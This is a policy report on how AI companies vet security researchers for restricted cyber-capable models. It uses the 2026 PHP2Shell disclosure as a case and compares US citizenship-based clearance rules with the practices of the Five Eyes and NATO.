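# Citizenship Requirements and the Vetting of Security Researchers for AI Access

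## Clearances, vulnerability research and restricted AI tools

Vulnerability research is the search for security flaws in software or hardware. It is done around the world by employees of security firms and software makers, academics, volunteers, and freelancers who live on the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. During 2026, AI models became so good at this work that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest models, began to restrict some of this capability and check who was asking for it. Researchers who pass the check get vetted cyber access, which means fewer refusals on security tasks or the use of a specialised model closed to the public.

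Governments have vetted people for restricted access for much longer than AI companies have. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level, and most governments grant clearances only to their own citizens. An AI company that models its vetting on clearances has to decide whether to require citizenship too and, if not, how else a researcher's nationality should affect access.

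### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets an attacker make it do something its developers never intended. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on getting AI security tools to defenders ahead of attackers, distinguishes it from a misconfiguration, which is a weakness in how the product was set up. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, relied on the lack of a second login check in the company's remote-access system, not on a major vulnerability. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Many vulnerabilities never get one, which greatly affects how quickly people fix them.

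PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under certain conditions let an attacker without an account run code on a server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the flaws arose when a request ran out of its allotted memory at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid.

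People had been close to this flaw for years. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that reported the flaw, describes a related memory-limit flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004 and a 2020 bug report that drew little attention. In 2024 the French firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and organised by the American nonprofit OSTIF. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. But no one had an exploit, and every candidate fix threatened to break something else. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

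OpenAI had invited Calif into Patch the Planet. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that this programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported a reliable working exploit on 11 August, which ended the delay. It had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP, and it attributes its success partly to asking the right questions about Esser's old findings. OpenAI reported the same root cause, also on 11 August. Wiz, a cloud-security company founded in Israel, reported further routes of attack on 24 August.

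The flaw then went through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the vendor (whoever maintains the software), the two agree on a disclosure date, and everyone keeps the flaw secret until a patch is ready. The vendor here was the PHP security team. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes it as a small group of volunteers and contractors who try to reproduce each report before giving a verdict. The patch came 71 days after Calif's report. A flaw with no patch is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to apply one, though stricter usage reserves the term for flaws the vendor does not yet know about.

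Details of the flaws leaked shortly before the agreed silence was due to end. Their identifying numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies spread after it removed the video. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the Foundation accuses the software distributor Chainguard, which had the patch in advance, of releasing it before the agreed time. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment. The Foundation brought its own release forward by a day. Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October.

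Companies and governments then took hundreds of websites offline while they patched, and Greig cites Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency, and a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive any fix. The first confirmed break-in that Jones (2026) reported, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, was on decoy servers set up by researchers. A day later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network tied to the US government. The mass hacking that many people feared did not come, and at the end of October Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted it. On 19 November,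 however, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that one of them came from an incomplete October fix.

One bug therefore involved a German agency, a French auditor, an American AI company, a firm with Israeli roots and a Dutch ministry's websites. According to Calif's illustrated account, the bug was discovered in Florida.

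Many researchers instead use bug bounties, which are vendors' standing offers to pay for valid reports. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, traces bounties and legal protection for good-faith researchers to the same norms that produced coordinated disclosure. A bounty programme doesn't need to know much about the finder, because the vendor can test the report. The PHP team has published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Vetted cyber access is granted before there is any report to test, so OpenAI had to judge the people when it chose Calif.

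### Why AI companies restrict cyber work

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published in February 2026, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why it is hard to tell legitimate security work from malicious activity. A developer could make this request to patch the code, or an attacker could make it to break in. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and runs automated classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity. The company concedes that both measures also affect people doing legitimate security work.

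The ambiguity is worse in the PHP case than the example suggests. PHP's maintainers had known of the memory problem since 2024 but had not fixed it, in part because nobody could show an attack. Calif's exploit made the fix a top priority. A rule that let a model help find flaws but never exploit them would have blocked the step that got this flaw repaired. Yet until Calif sent its report, its work with the model could have looked the same as an attacker's.

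Because the request alone does not settle the matter, companies consider who is making it. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* had stated the principle that access should scale with "trust, validation, and safeguards". The policy term is differential access, which means shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt explain the urgency by citing a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously, and estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. Attackers also have strong incentives and few procedures to follow, while a hospital or a water utility may need months to adopt a new tool.

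The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* criticizes tiered access on the grounds that it does not stop attackers from obtaining capable models elsewhere but does prevent defenders who were not selected from scanning their own code. The cases for and against restriction are closer than they sound. If rivals are a few months behind, restricting a model delays attackers by a few months, and the value of that delay depends on how many capable defenders get access before it ends. Each good researcher who is excluded reduces that value, though it is hard to say by how much for any one person. In the PHP case, OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day as Calif, so the flaw would probably have come to light without Calif, though perhaps not with the same range of working attacks.

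For now, the companies largely decide who gets access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed in June. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt doubt that companies can choose well alone, because they cannot see governments' classified intelligence about threats. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader drift in which decisions about who may use these models move out of open politics and become a matter of national security. When access is treated as a national security matter, security clearances are the obvious way to vet users.

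### The clearance as a model

Before granting a clearance, a government confirms the applicant's identity and checks their criminal record, debts and foreign contacts, sometimes by interviewing people who know them. It repeats or continues the checks afterwards and can withdraw the clearance. Even a cleared person may see a given secret only if their job requires it.

Clearances appeal to AI companies because they assess the person, which a company needs when it cannot tell intent from a request. They also draw on police and intelligence records that no company can access. Many people already hold a clearance, so a company could accept it as evidence instead of doing the vetting itself.

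Security clearances are a poor model for AI access in other respects too. A government grants them to protect its own secrets under its own law, and it can prosecute a holder who gives those secrets away. An AI company is protecting a capability that it sells in many countries, and it has no power to prosecute. However, the company can monitor how a researcher uses a model and close the account the same day, whereas a government cannot take back a secret that someone has read. The company still cannot recall an exploit that the researcher has already built. Because it can act after granting access, it has less reason to rely entirely on vetting beforehand, and so less reason to copy a strict entry rule such as citizenship.

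### Five facts that "nationality" blurs

People who say that a tool should be closed to certain nationalities may have any of five different facts in mind.

| Fact | What settles it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Each state's nationality law; a person may have one citizenship, several or none | Naturalisation, renunciation, or withdrawal by the state |
| Country of birth | Where the birth took place | Never |
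| Legal residence | A state's permission, or a right under its law, to live there | A move, or the end of a permit |
| Present location | Where the person is while using the tool | Within hours |
| State that controls the employer | Who owns the firm, and which government has legal power over it | A new job, or the sale of the firm |

Suppose a researcher born in Iran is now a Swedish citizen living in Germany. She works for a Berlin firm owned by a United Arab Emirates state fund, and this week she is at a conference in Las Vegas. An American rule against foreign citizens would exclude her. So would a rule against people born in Iran, although a colleague born in Malmö would pass it. A block on connections from outside the United States would affect her only after she flies home, and she could get around it with a VPN. A rule about employers would depend on the Emirati fund, not on anything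 about her. Even her citizenship is unclear, because Iran makes its nationality hard to give up and may still count her as Iranian.

These rules differ in how much work they take to apply, as well as in whom they cover. A company can estimate a person's location instantly from their network connection. It has to ask for documents to learn a place of birth or a second citizenship, and it may have to trace an employer's ultimate ownership through several layers of holding companies.

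### Three questions for vetting

A company collects facts about a researcher to answer three questions: who the person is, whether they are reliable, and which state could compel them.

The methods for establishing identity are the most mature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that AI developers borrow from banks, which must know their customers to keep out money launderers. American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, for instance from a government-issued document. A passport from any state is useful here if the developer can verify it.

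Reliability means that the person will use the tool for the stated purpose, keep findings private and protect the account. The natural evidence is a record of past work, which OpenAI looks for when it gives grants to teams with a history of finding and fixing flaws. None of the five facts in the table is direct evidence of reliability. The PHP case supports this, because the leaks resulted from a slip with a video and, if the Foundation is right, a broken agreement. Calif had passed OpenAI's selection and Chainguard had a place on the list for early patches, so their identities were known, and there is no sign that any government pressured either.

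Compulsion depends on a state's power over someone. Even a scrupulous researcher may hand over findings, tools or a login because the law requires it, her employer orders it, or officials threaten her relatives. The five facts help in assessing this risk, though some help more than others. The state where she is now can detain her. The state that controls her employer can give the firm orders. A state of citizenship can refuse to renew her passport, or wait to act until she visits home. Her country of birth is at best a hint that family members still live there. The risk can also change if her firm is taken over or she visits her parents, so a company that asks about compulsion only when she signs up will be relying on an old answer.

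## Why security clearances require citizenship, and the exception for non-citizens

The United States reserves clearances for its own citizens by presidential order. In 1994 Congress told the President to set procedures for access to classified information, and the following August President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12968* (1995). Section 3.1(b) limits clearances to US citizens whose investigation gives positive evidence of loyalty, reliability, sound judgment, and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

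The same order forbids discrimination by national origin, so a naturalized U.S. citizen born in Tehran can be a candidate for a clearance, but a Canadian can't be one even after living in Ohio for thirty years without becoming a U.S. citizen.

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), in section 117.10 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires private firms that do classified work for the government to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. Applicants who claim citizenship must produce original or certified documents, although an expired US passport is acceptable.

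Neither text appears to have changed on this point in 2025 or 2026. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, records no amendment to section 117.10 as of 17 July 2026. President George W. Bush amended Executive Order 12968 in 2008. President Trump signed two orders on clearances in January 2025, but according to ClearanceJobs' *Trump Signs Two Security Clearance Related Executive Orders* (2025), they revoked the clearances of 51 named people and gave interim access to some presidential appointees. The Defense Department proposed a rule in May 2026, but it applies to companies. According to the National Law Review, it would require those with defence contracts above $5 million to disclose foreign ownership and influence, even if they handle nothing classified.

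### What the rule assumes

The order doesn't explain why it requires citizenship. The usual reasons are allegiance, the government's legal authority over the person, and records that investigators can check. All three apply well to a typical American applicant, but they apply poorly to some citizens and fairly well to some foreigners.

The argument from allegiance is that a citizen owes loyalty to the United States and a foreigner owes it to another state. It assumes that legal status predicts behaviour, but the government relies on that assumption only as a starting point and investigates citizens too. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which every federal agency uses for clearance decisions, state that there is "no positive test" for allegiance and list only warning signs, such as support for sabotage or a habit of putting another country's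 interests first.

Legal reach matters because a secret is safer with someone the government can punish for revealing it. Everyone with access signs a non-disclosure agreement, which helps the United States bring a civil or administrative action against a person who breaks it, according to a Defense Department pamphlet reposted by the document archive The Black Vault. That helps only if American courts can reach the person or at least their property. Citizenship doesn't settle this, since an American who has settled in Moscow is harder to reach than a German engineer with a house and a pension in Virginia. But the German can go home, and Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. The government can therefore learn something from a person's citizenship, mostly about what would happen after a betrayal.

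The argument from records is the most practical of the three. As a condition of access, Executive Order 12968 requires people to let investigators see their records at financial institutions, their credit reports, and records of their foreign travel held by companies in the United States. The consent lasts for as long as they have access and three years afterwards. These records are most useful for vetting people who have lived in America, whatever their citizenship. A citizen who grew up in Jakarta may have fewer of them than a Canadian who has spent her whole career in Chicago. Checks can also cross borders. The order allows US agencies to investigate people in the United States for foreign governments, with the person's consent, and allies depend on similar help when they accept each other's clearances.

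A government could test all of this directly, applicant by applicant, and would make fewer mistakes about individuals. But it would need far more investigators and would sometimes clear someone who is a security risk, the mistake it fears most. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that clearance decisions should err, if they must, on the side of denial. A citizenship rule errs on that side and requires checking only one document. The government loses little by excluding non-citizens as long as it can find a citizen to do the job, which is why the exception for non-citizens depends on whether it can.

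### Citizens with foreign ties

Once applicants have proved their US citizenship, trained officials called adjudicators assess them against thirteen guidelines. RAND, the American research organisation, summarises the method as a common-sense judgment about the whole person in which no single issue is automatically disqualifying. Lack of US citizenship, by contrast, normally rules applicants out before this assessment begins.

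The guideline on foreign preference covers people who act as though they favour another country. ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017) reports that under the 2005 version, which applied until 2017, exercising any right of a foreign citizenship after becoming an American was disqualifying, whichever country it was. Under the current text, neither holding a second citizenship nor using its privileges is disqualifying by itself. An adjudicator needs objective evidence of a conflict with US interests or of an attempt to hide something. Failing to report a foreign passport, using one to enter or leave the United States, or taking a post in a foreign government or army can, for example, count against an applicant. It helps if the applicant has the second citizenship only through parents or birthplace, or is willing to renounce one that conflicts with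 US interests.

Foreign influence is a separate guideline and in practice a bigger obstacle for naturalised citizens. Adjudicators must judge whether an applicant's relatives, friends, property or business abroad create a "heightened risk" of pressure or inducement. The country matters a great deal, as do the closeness of the relationship, the relative's job, and the strength of the applicant's own ties to the United States.

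The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputed clearance cases involving contractors' staff, decided two cases in 2026 that show the difference. The same judge heard both, and both applicants were 35-year-old naturalised Americans.

The first decision, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (2026), concerned a man who fled Iraq in 2013 after a militia threatened him. He came to the United States as a refugee, became a citizen in 2019 and bought a house. In 2023 he sold it and took his family back to Iraq, and he later applied to work there as a linguist for an American defence contractor. The judge found no foreign preference, because living in a country, even a hostile one, does not by itself trigger that guideline. The judge still denied him a clearance, concluding that he was too vulnerable to pressure on his family. His wife and children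 lived with him in Iraq, his parents and siblings were there too, and he feared for his children enough to forbid them to mention their American citizenship. Under a 1960 presidential order that also governs these cases, such a denial is not a finding of disloyalty.

The other applicant, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00407* (2026) from the same office, won. She was a national security analyst at an American university who was born in Moldova, first came to the United States as a fifteen-year-old exchange student and became a citizen in 2021. The government objected to her relatives in Moldova, Romania and Ukraine, and to her Russian stepmother. Her list of foreign contacts was longer than the Iraqi-born man's, but her father had abandoned the family when she was a child, she disliked her stepmother, and her grandparents in Ukraine had dementia and no telephone. Her mother, husband and child were all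 in the United States. She applied in March 2022, and the decision came in June 2026.

Other decisions follow the same pattern. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01672* (2026) the judge found no foreign preference, and in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026) the applicant overcame that concern, but both applicants were refused clearances over foreign influence. The applicants in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606* (2026) and *ISCR Case No. 14-02563* (2015), the latter a woman with family in Ukraine, overcame the foreign-influence concern and got clearances. The government had already raised an objection in all these cases, so they can't show how often naturalised citizens are cleared without an objection.

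The American clearance system already has a guideline for judging how exposed a person is to a foreign state, based mainly on where their family lives and how close the person is to them. The citizenship requirement prevents adjudicators from applying it to most foreigners. A Norwegian with no living relatives and twenty years in Maryland would raise little concern about foreign influence, but she can't get a clearance. An AI company could adopt the guideline without the citizenship requirement.

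### How a non-citizen gets limited access

The exception is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information without holding a clearance. A contractor with a classified contract can request one only if it urgently needs someone with "unique or unusual skills or expertise" for that contract and no American who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the request. *DODI 5200.02* contains a similar exception for the Defense Department's own staffing when no such American can supply the expertise.

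Before applying for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), the contractor must confirm that the United States is willing to release the information to the person's country. According to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles these applications, this requires either a written decision from an official with authority over foreign disclosure or a State Department export licence. The LAA does not replace the licence.

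The sponsor then gives its justification on a Department of Defense form, *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), which the official responsible for the contract must endorse. The contractor attaches the person's passport or other proof of foreign citizenship, the disclosure decision or licence, and any clearance certificate from the person's own government. The contractor also needs an approved technology control plan, a set of written rules on which staff may access controlled technology and under what supervision.

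The investigation begins only after DCSA has approved the application. It is the same one the government uses for Top Secret clearances, although an LAA goes no higher than Secret, one level below. Anyone who has lived abroad in the past ten years may have to complete extra forms for each country. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency may approve limited access only if it can properly investigate those ten years. According to STIG Viewer (2025), a website that publishes the Defense Department's security checklists, a senior Pentagon intelligence official must approve the LAA if geography, politics or illness prevents the full investigation or a supplementary polygraph test. Unlike citizens, non-citizens cannot get temporary access while the checks are under way.

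An approved LAA still leaves most of the classified world closed:

| Information | Access under an LAA |
|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret, releasable to the holder's country of citizenship | Yes, if the approved project needs it |
| Top Secret | No |
| Nuclear weapons data (Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data) | No |
| Communications security, such as the keys and equipment that protect government messages | No |
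| Intelligence information | No |
| Information from another government | No, unless that government consents in writing |
| NATO information | Only for citizens of NATO members, on a NATO contract, with a certificate from their own government |

For a vulnerability researcher, the bars on access to intelligence and communications security information probably matter more than the bar on Top Secret information. Much of what a government might want from such a researcher would fall under one of the first two, even at the Secret level.

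The holder also works under supervision. A newer checklist from STIG Viewer (2026) requires a cleared American to keep continuous control of classified material and bars LAA holders from uncontrolled access to the safes, vaults and rooms where others store or discuss it. On computer systems, LAA holders may see only information specifically authorised for them.

A non-citizen's Limited Access Authorization (LAA) covers one programme or project, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) cancels it when the work is finished. If the holder sees anything classified outside that scope, DCSA treats it as a compromise of classified information. The contractor must report a change of contract or of the holder's citizenship. An LAA holder who changes projects needs a new LAA, whereas another agency will generally accept a citizen's existing clearance when the person moves to a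 new job. The regulation reserves LAAs for "rare circumstances", and DCSA's guidance gives no figure for how many are in force.

### A Ukrainian reverse engineer in Poland

Reverse engineers take finished software apart to learn how it works, usually without seeing the source code. One such engineer might be a Ukrainian citizen living in Kraków who has spent years analyzing the malware Russian hackers use against Ukrainian power companies. An American contractor with a classified contract to protect similar equipment might want to hire her.

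She might well meet the requirement for rare expertise. Plenty of Americans can reverse engineer software, but few have seen this malware firsthand, and the contractor could argue that none of them is readily available. The disclosure decision is less certain. It depends on whether the United States will release this particular information to Ukraine, her country of citizenship. Living in Poland doesn't change that, and although Poland is in NATO, living there doesn't qualify her for the exception for NATO information.

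The case stops here because DCSA prohibits contractors from assigning a foreign national outside the United States to a programme that involves classified access, even one who intends to become American. She can't get an LAA while she works from Kraków, whatever her expertise or sponsorship. The contractor can't avoid this by making her a consultant. The regulation lets consultants work abroad under a written agreement, but it also counts them as the contractor's employees for security purposes, and DCSA's guidance rules out sending consultants abroad for classified work. The application fails because of where she lives, before anyone has checked her references, finances or family.

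Suppose she is willing to move to Virginia and gets a visa. Investigators would then have to cover ten years of her life in Ukraine and Poland. Polish authorities could probably help with the recent years, but if she comes from a town under Russian occupation, her school, court and police records may be out of reach. The contractor would also need the senior Pentagon approval. If all of this worked, she would have supervised access to one project until it ended.

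Her cousin, who has the same grandparents in Ukraine but became a US citizen in 2021, could apply for a full clearance. The 2015 and 2026 decisions show that relatives in Ukraine do not necessarily prevent someone from getting a clearance. Naturalisation usually requires at least five years of permanent residence, so it does not help a contractor that needs the engineer now.

The government could still bring her in without the contractor. The regulation does not stop agencies from giving access directly to people they choose. Under Executive Order 12968, the head of an agency may also waive the normal conditions for non-citizens to further "substantial national security interests", though this helps only someone the agency already knows it wants.

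A non-citizen freelancer who lives on bug bounties could not apply for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), because only a contractor can submit the request. Section 117.10 bars a contractor from submitting requests for anyone other than its own employees and consultants, so it cannot apply for a subcontractor's staff. It also may not build up a pool of cleared people for possible future work. Bounty work also involves no classified contract for an official to endorse and no specified information for the freelancer to see.

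An American freelancer can't get a clearance on his own either. He is a citizen and might pass every check, but the contractor route also requires an employer or client that needs him for classified work. A contractor may start the process once the freelancer has accepted a written job offer. While he stays independent, he has no clearance to show, so an AI company that required one would turn away independent American bounty hunters as well as foreign ones.

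## How Five Eyes and NATO countries accept each other's clearances

The United States shows many foreigners classified information without issuing them a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), because their own governments have cleared them. Under allied recognition, one government accepts a clearance that another has granted its own citizen. The practice is most developed within NATO and among the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

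### A British analyst on an American project

Suppose an American agency has a Secret project on flaws in power-station software and wants help from an analyst in Bristol. She is a British citizen, and her employer does defence work.

Before two governments accept each other's clearances, they need a security agreement. Each promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as the other does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and to get the other's consent before passing it to a third country. The usual American version, a General Security Agreement, does not require either government to share anything.

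Britain then vets the analyst under its own rules, and the United States does not repeat the investigation. For Secret material she would normally need a Security Check, which covers her criminal record, her credit history and any files on her held by MI5, the domestic security service. The UK government's *National security vetting* lists access to some material from other countries among the reasons for a Security Check, so the American work can itself justify the check.

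Next, the British security authority sends its American counterpart an assurance confirming her identity and clearance level. It has to come from the government, because a certificate she brought herself might be forged or out of date. Governments confirm companies' clearances the same way. According to DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, an American contractor that wants a foreign subcontractor for classified work must have DCSA confirm the subcontractor's clearance with its government, and must renew that confirmation every year. The contractor also needs an export authorisation before it negotiates the contract.

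The analyst still can't read a document unless the United States is willing to release it to Britain. American officials mark that decision on the document. "REL TO USA, GBR" means they may release it to Britain, while "NOFORN" bars all foreign nationals from seeing it, however well their governments have vetted them. The official in charge of the project also decides whether she needs the document for her work, just as for any cleared American.

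### NATO certificates

NATO relies on each member country to vet and clear its own citizens for NATO information, which has its own classification levels up to COSMIC Top Secret. The country can issue a certificate to prove the clearance. In Canada, a NATO Secret clearance lasts ten years and a COSMIC Top Secret clearance lasts five, according to *Chapter 2*, an archived part of Public Services and Procurement Canada's manual for contractors.

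These certificates let some foreigners who work for American companies see classified material without an American clearance. The Norwegian who has lived in Maryland for twenty years might work for a company that wins a NATO contract. The NATO body that awarded the contract would write a selection letter confirming that she needs access. Her employer would send DCSA the letter, her passport, an information sheet, and her certificate if she has it. DCSA would then check her clearance with the Norwegian government and tell the company's security officer the result. The officer would brief her on NATO's rules and request a visit to each site named in the letter. If she moved to another NATO contract, she would need a new letter.

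Norway has to vouch for her, but she hasn't lived there for two decades, and most of the useful records are in Maryland. With her consent, Norway could ask American agencies for help, but the United States still can't make the decision.

Americans whom NATO employs directly get no extra access to US classified information through their citizenship. They represent NATO's interests, so they can see it only if they need it and the United States has already authorised its release to NATO.

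### The limits of recognition

Allied recognition lets governments share particular information with each other. It does not give the analyst in Bristol a US clearance, and a second American agency that wants her help must get its own assurance and decide what it can release. If the project file includes a French report, the United States must also follow any conditions France set when it shared the report.

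She also depends on her employer. UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, guidance from Britain's main vetting agency, explains that an applicant needs a sponsor to confirm that the role requires clearance. The sponsoring authority, not the individual, then owns the clearance. In Canada, the archived manual allows an organisation to submit someone for clearance only if that person has started work or has a contract to start within 60 days. The clearance ends when the person leaves. A freelancer in Bristol or Toronto who earns a living from bug bounties therefore probably has no clearance for his government to confirm, like his American counterpart.

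The host can refuse access even when there is a sponsor, a valid clearance and a security agreement. It may decide that the information is too sensitive for any foreigner, or that someone already on the project can do the work.

AI companies are not part of this exchange. Britain sends its assurances to other governments under agreements that protect classified information, and a commercial AI model is not classified. To accept the analyst's clearance, a company would need a new way to confirm it with the British government, or would have to rely on her employer's statement that she holds it.

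### Who can get a clearance in the other four countries

When allies accept each other's clearances, the holder is usually a citizen of the country that granted the clearance, but not all of the other Five Eyes countries restrict clearances to citizens as strictly as the United States does.

| Country | Citizenship | Background that officials normally need to check | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
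| United Kingdom | Required for a limited number of reserved posts | 3 to 10 years of UK residence, depending on level | Officials may accept less if they can still make adequate checks |
| Canada | Required for Top Secret | 10 years for Secret and above | Other evidence can replace foreign records; a minister can grant temporary exceptions |
| Australia | Required at every level | 5 years at the lowest level, 10 or more above it | The sponsoring agency can seek a waiver of either requirement |
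| New Zealand | Residents can qualify at lower levels; intelligence jobs normally require ten years' citizenship of a Five Eyes country | 5 years at lower levels, 15 for the highest | Intelligence agencies occasionally consider more recent citizens |

In Britain, nationality is usually one consideration among several. UKSV's *Vetting explained* (updated October 2025) says officials may need to understand applicants' nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with Britain. It adds that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". The reserved posts include those in the intelligence agencies, and the UK government's 2007 guidance, *Civil Service Nationality Rules*, allows further residence or nationality conditions for some of them.

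British vetters care more about residence. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), which the government still publishes, says people normally need to have lived in the UK long enough for "meaningful checks". A shorter stay does not necessarily rule someone out. The decision maker has to consider which checks are possible and whether they provide enough assurance. For a Security Check, these can include checks of other countries' criminal and security records.

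The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025), which took effect on 6 January 2025, limits new Top Secret clearances to citizens, for both employees and contractors. If officials can't verify an applicant's citizenship, they cancel the application. People who already held posts requiring this clearance count as meeting the citizenship requirement for up to five years, as long as their clearance remains valid.

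A non-citizen can get a Canadian Secret clearance. Officials verify ten years of background and obtain a credit report, a criminal record check and an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Applicants who spent more than six months in a row abroad during those years must account for that time. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Apply for a security screening* calls for the addresses, dates and reasons for each stay, and the names and citizenship of people the applicant stayed with.

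The directive lets applicants fill these gaps in several ways. A foreign university can write a reference, a foreign bank can supply a credit summary, and a vetting agency in a country with a suitable agreement can share what it knows. If getting a police certificate would put the applicant at undue risk, officials can look for other evidence of a clean record. But they can still refuse a clearance to someone who has done nothing wrong if CSIS has too little information to assess them.

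Australia is the closest of the four to the American position. Its Protective Security Policy Framework requires clearance holders to be citizens with a government sponsor and a background that officials can check. The sponsoring agency can ask to waive the citizenship or background requirement, but it must show an exceptional business need and assess the risk. Even with a waiver, non-citizens may not see documents marked AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only").

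New Zealand states the background test most plainly. Most jobs in its two main intelligence agencies, GCSB and NZSIS, require a Top Secret Special clearance. The agencies' *How to apply* says applicants for this clearance normally need a history that officials can check for fifteen years, or back to the age of 18. They must have lived in countries where the vetting team can make "meaningful and reliable" checks. Living overseas or coming from another country does not by itself exclude anyone.

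The two agencies add a citizenship condition for their own staff. Applicants should ideally have been New Zealand citizens for ten years, but people who have been British, American, Canadian or Australian citizens for that long can also apply if they have the right to live in New Zealand. A British citizen who has settled in Wellington can therefore apply for a job at New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, while a New Zealander living in Washington can't get an ordinary US clearance at any level.

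For clearances below the top level, New Zealand accepts citizens of countries outside the Five Eyes. As of 2024, the New Zealand Defence Force's *Application process* allowed residence visa holders to get low-level clearances for civilian jobs if they had spent the past five years in any of the Five Eyes countries and had a history that officials could verify. A Brazilian who spent those years in Melbourne and then got a New Zealand residence visa could qualify. The Ministry for Primary Industries, which is responsible for farming and biosecurity, strongly prefers New Zealand citizens at the Confidential level, according to its *What is a national security clearance?* The ministry also accepts citizens of a partner country and people who have lived in one for five years.

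### Citizenship or a checkable history

Canada may well grant a Secret clearance to an Indian citizen who has lived in Ottawa for twelve years but refuse one to a Canadian citizen who has just returned from twelve years in a country whose police do not answer foreign enquiries. The Indian applicant's record is much easier to check. In the United States, she could not have applied for the equivalent clearance.

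At this level, then, Canada, Britain and New Zealand rely mainly on whether an applicant's history can be checked. All three handle Secret or similar information and belong to the same intelligence partnership as the United States, so it is hard to argue that protecting such information always requires a citizens-only rule. They may be accepting more risk than the United States does, though, and none of these official pages includes figures on how often cleared non-citizens leak secrets.

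At the highest clearance levels, vetting depends on more than records. Canada has a citizenship rule for Top Secret, and New Zealand's intelligence agencies ask for ten years of citizenship on top of fifteen years of checkable history. Both evidently think they learn something from citizenship that they don't learn from a background check. New Zealand also counts British or American citizenship, which suggests that it is less concerned with allegiance to New Zealand in particular than with keeping out people whose main ties are to states outside the partnership.

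A test based on records also doesn't treat all nationalities alike. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that Royal Navy candidates from Pakistan, India and Nigeria had been unable to get clearances because the Navy's vetting staff had decided not to accept applicants without enough UK residence. That decision kept out most candidates who applied from those countries, though a Nigerian who had grown up in the UK would have been in a much better position than one applying from Nigeria.

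Replacing a citizenship rule with one that requires a checkable history would mostly help vulnerability researchers who have migrated to and settled in a country with good records and cooperative police. It would do little for a researcher who has always lived in Lagos or Karachi, unless vetters accepted a different kind of history, such as years of published work.

### AUKUS: a circle of approved organisations

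AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, has made arms exports among its members easier. American companies normally need a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to send military equipment or related technical data to another country. Since 1 September 2024, section 126.7 of those regulations has exempted many transfers among the three countries from this requirement.

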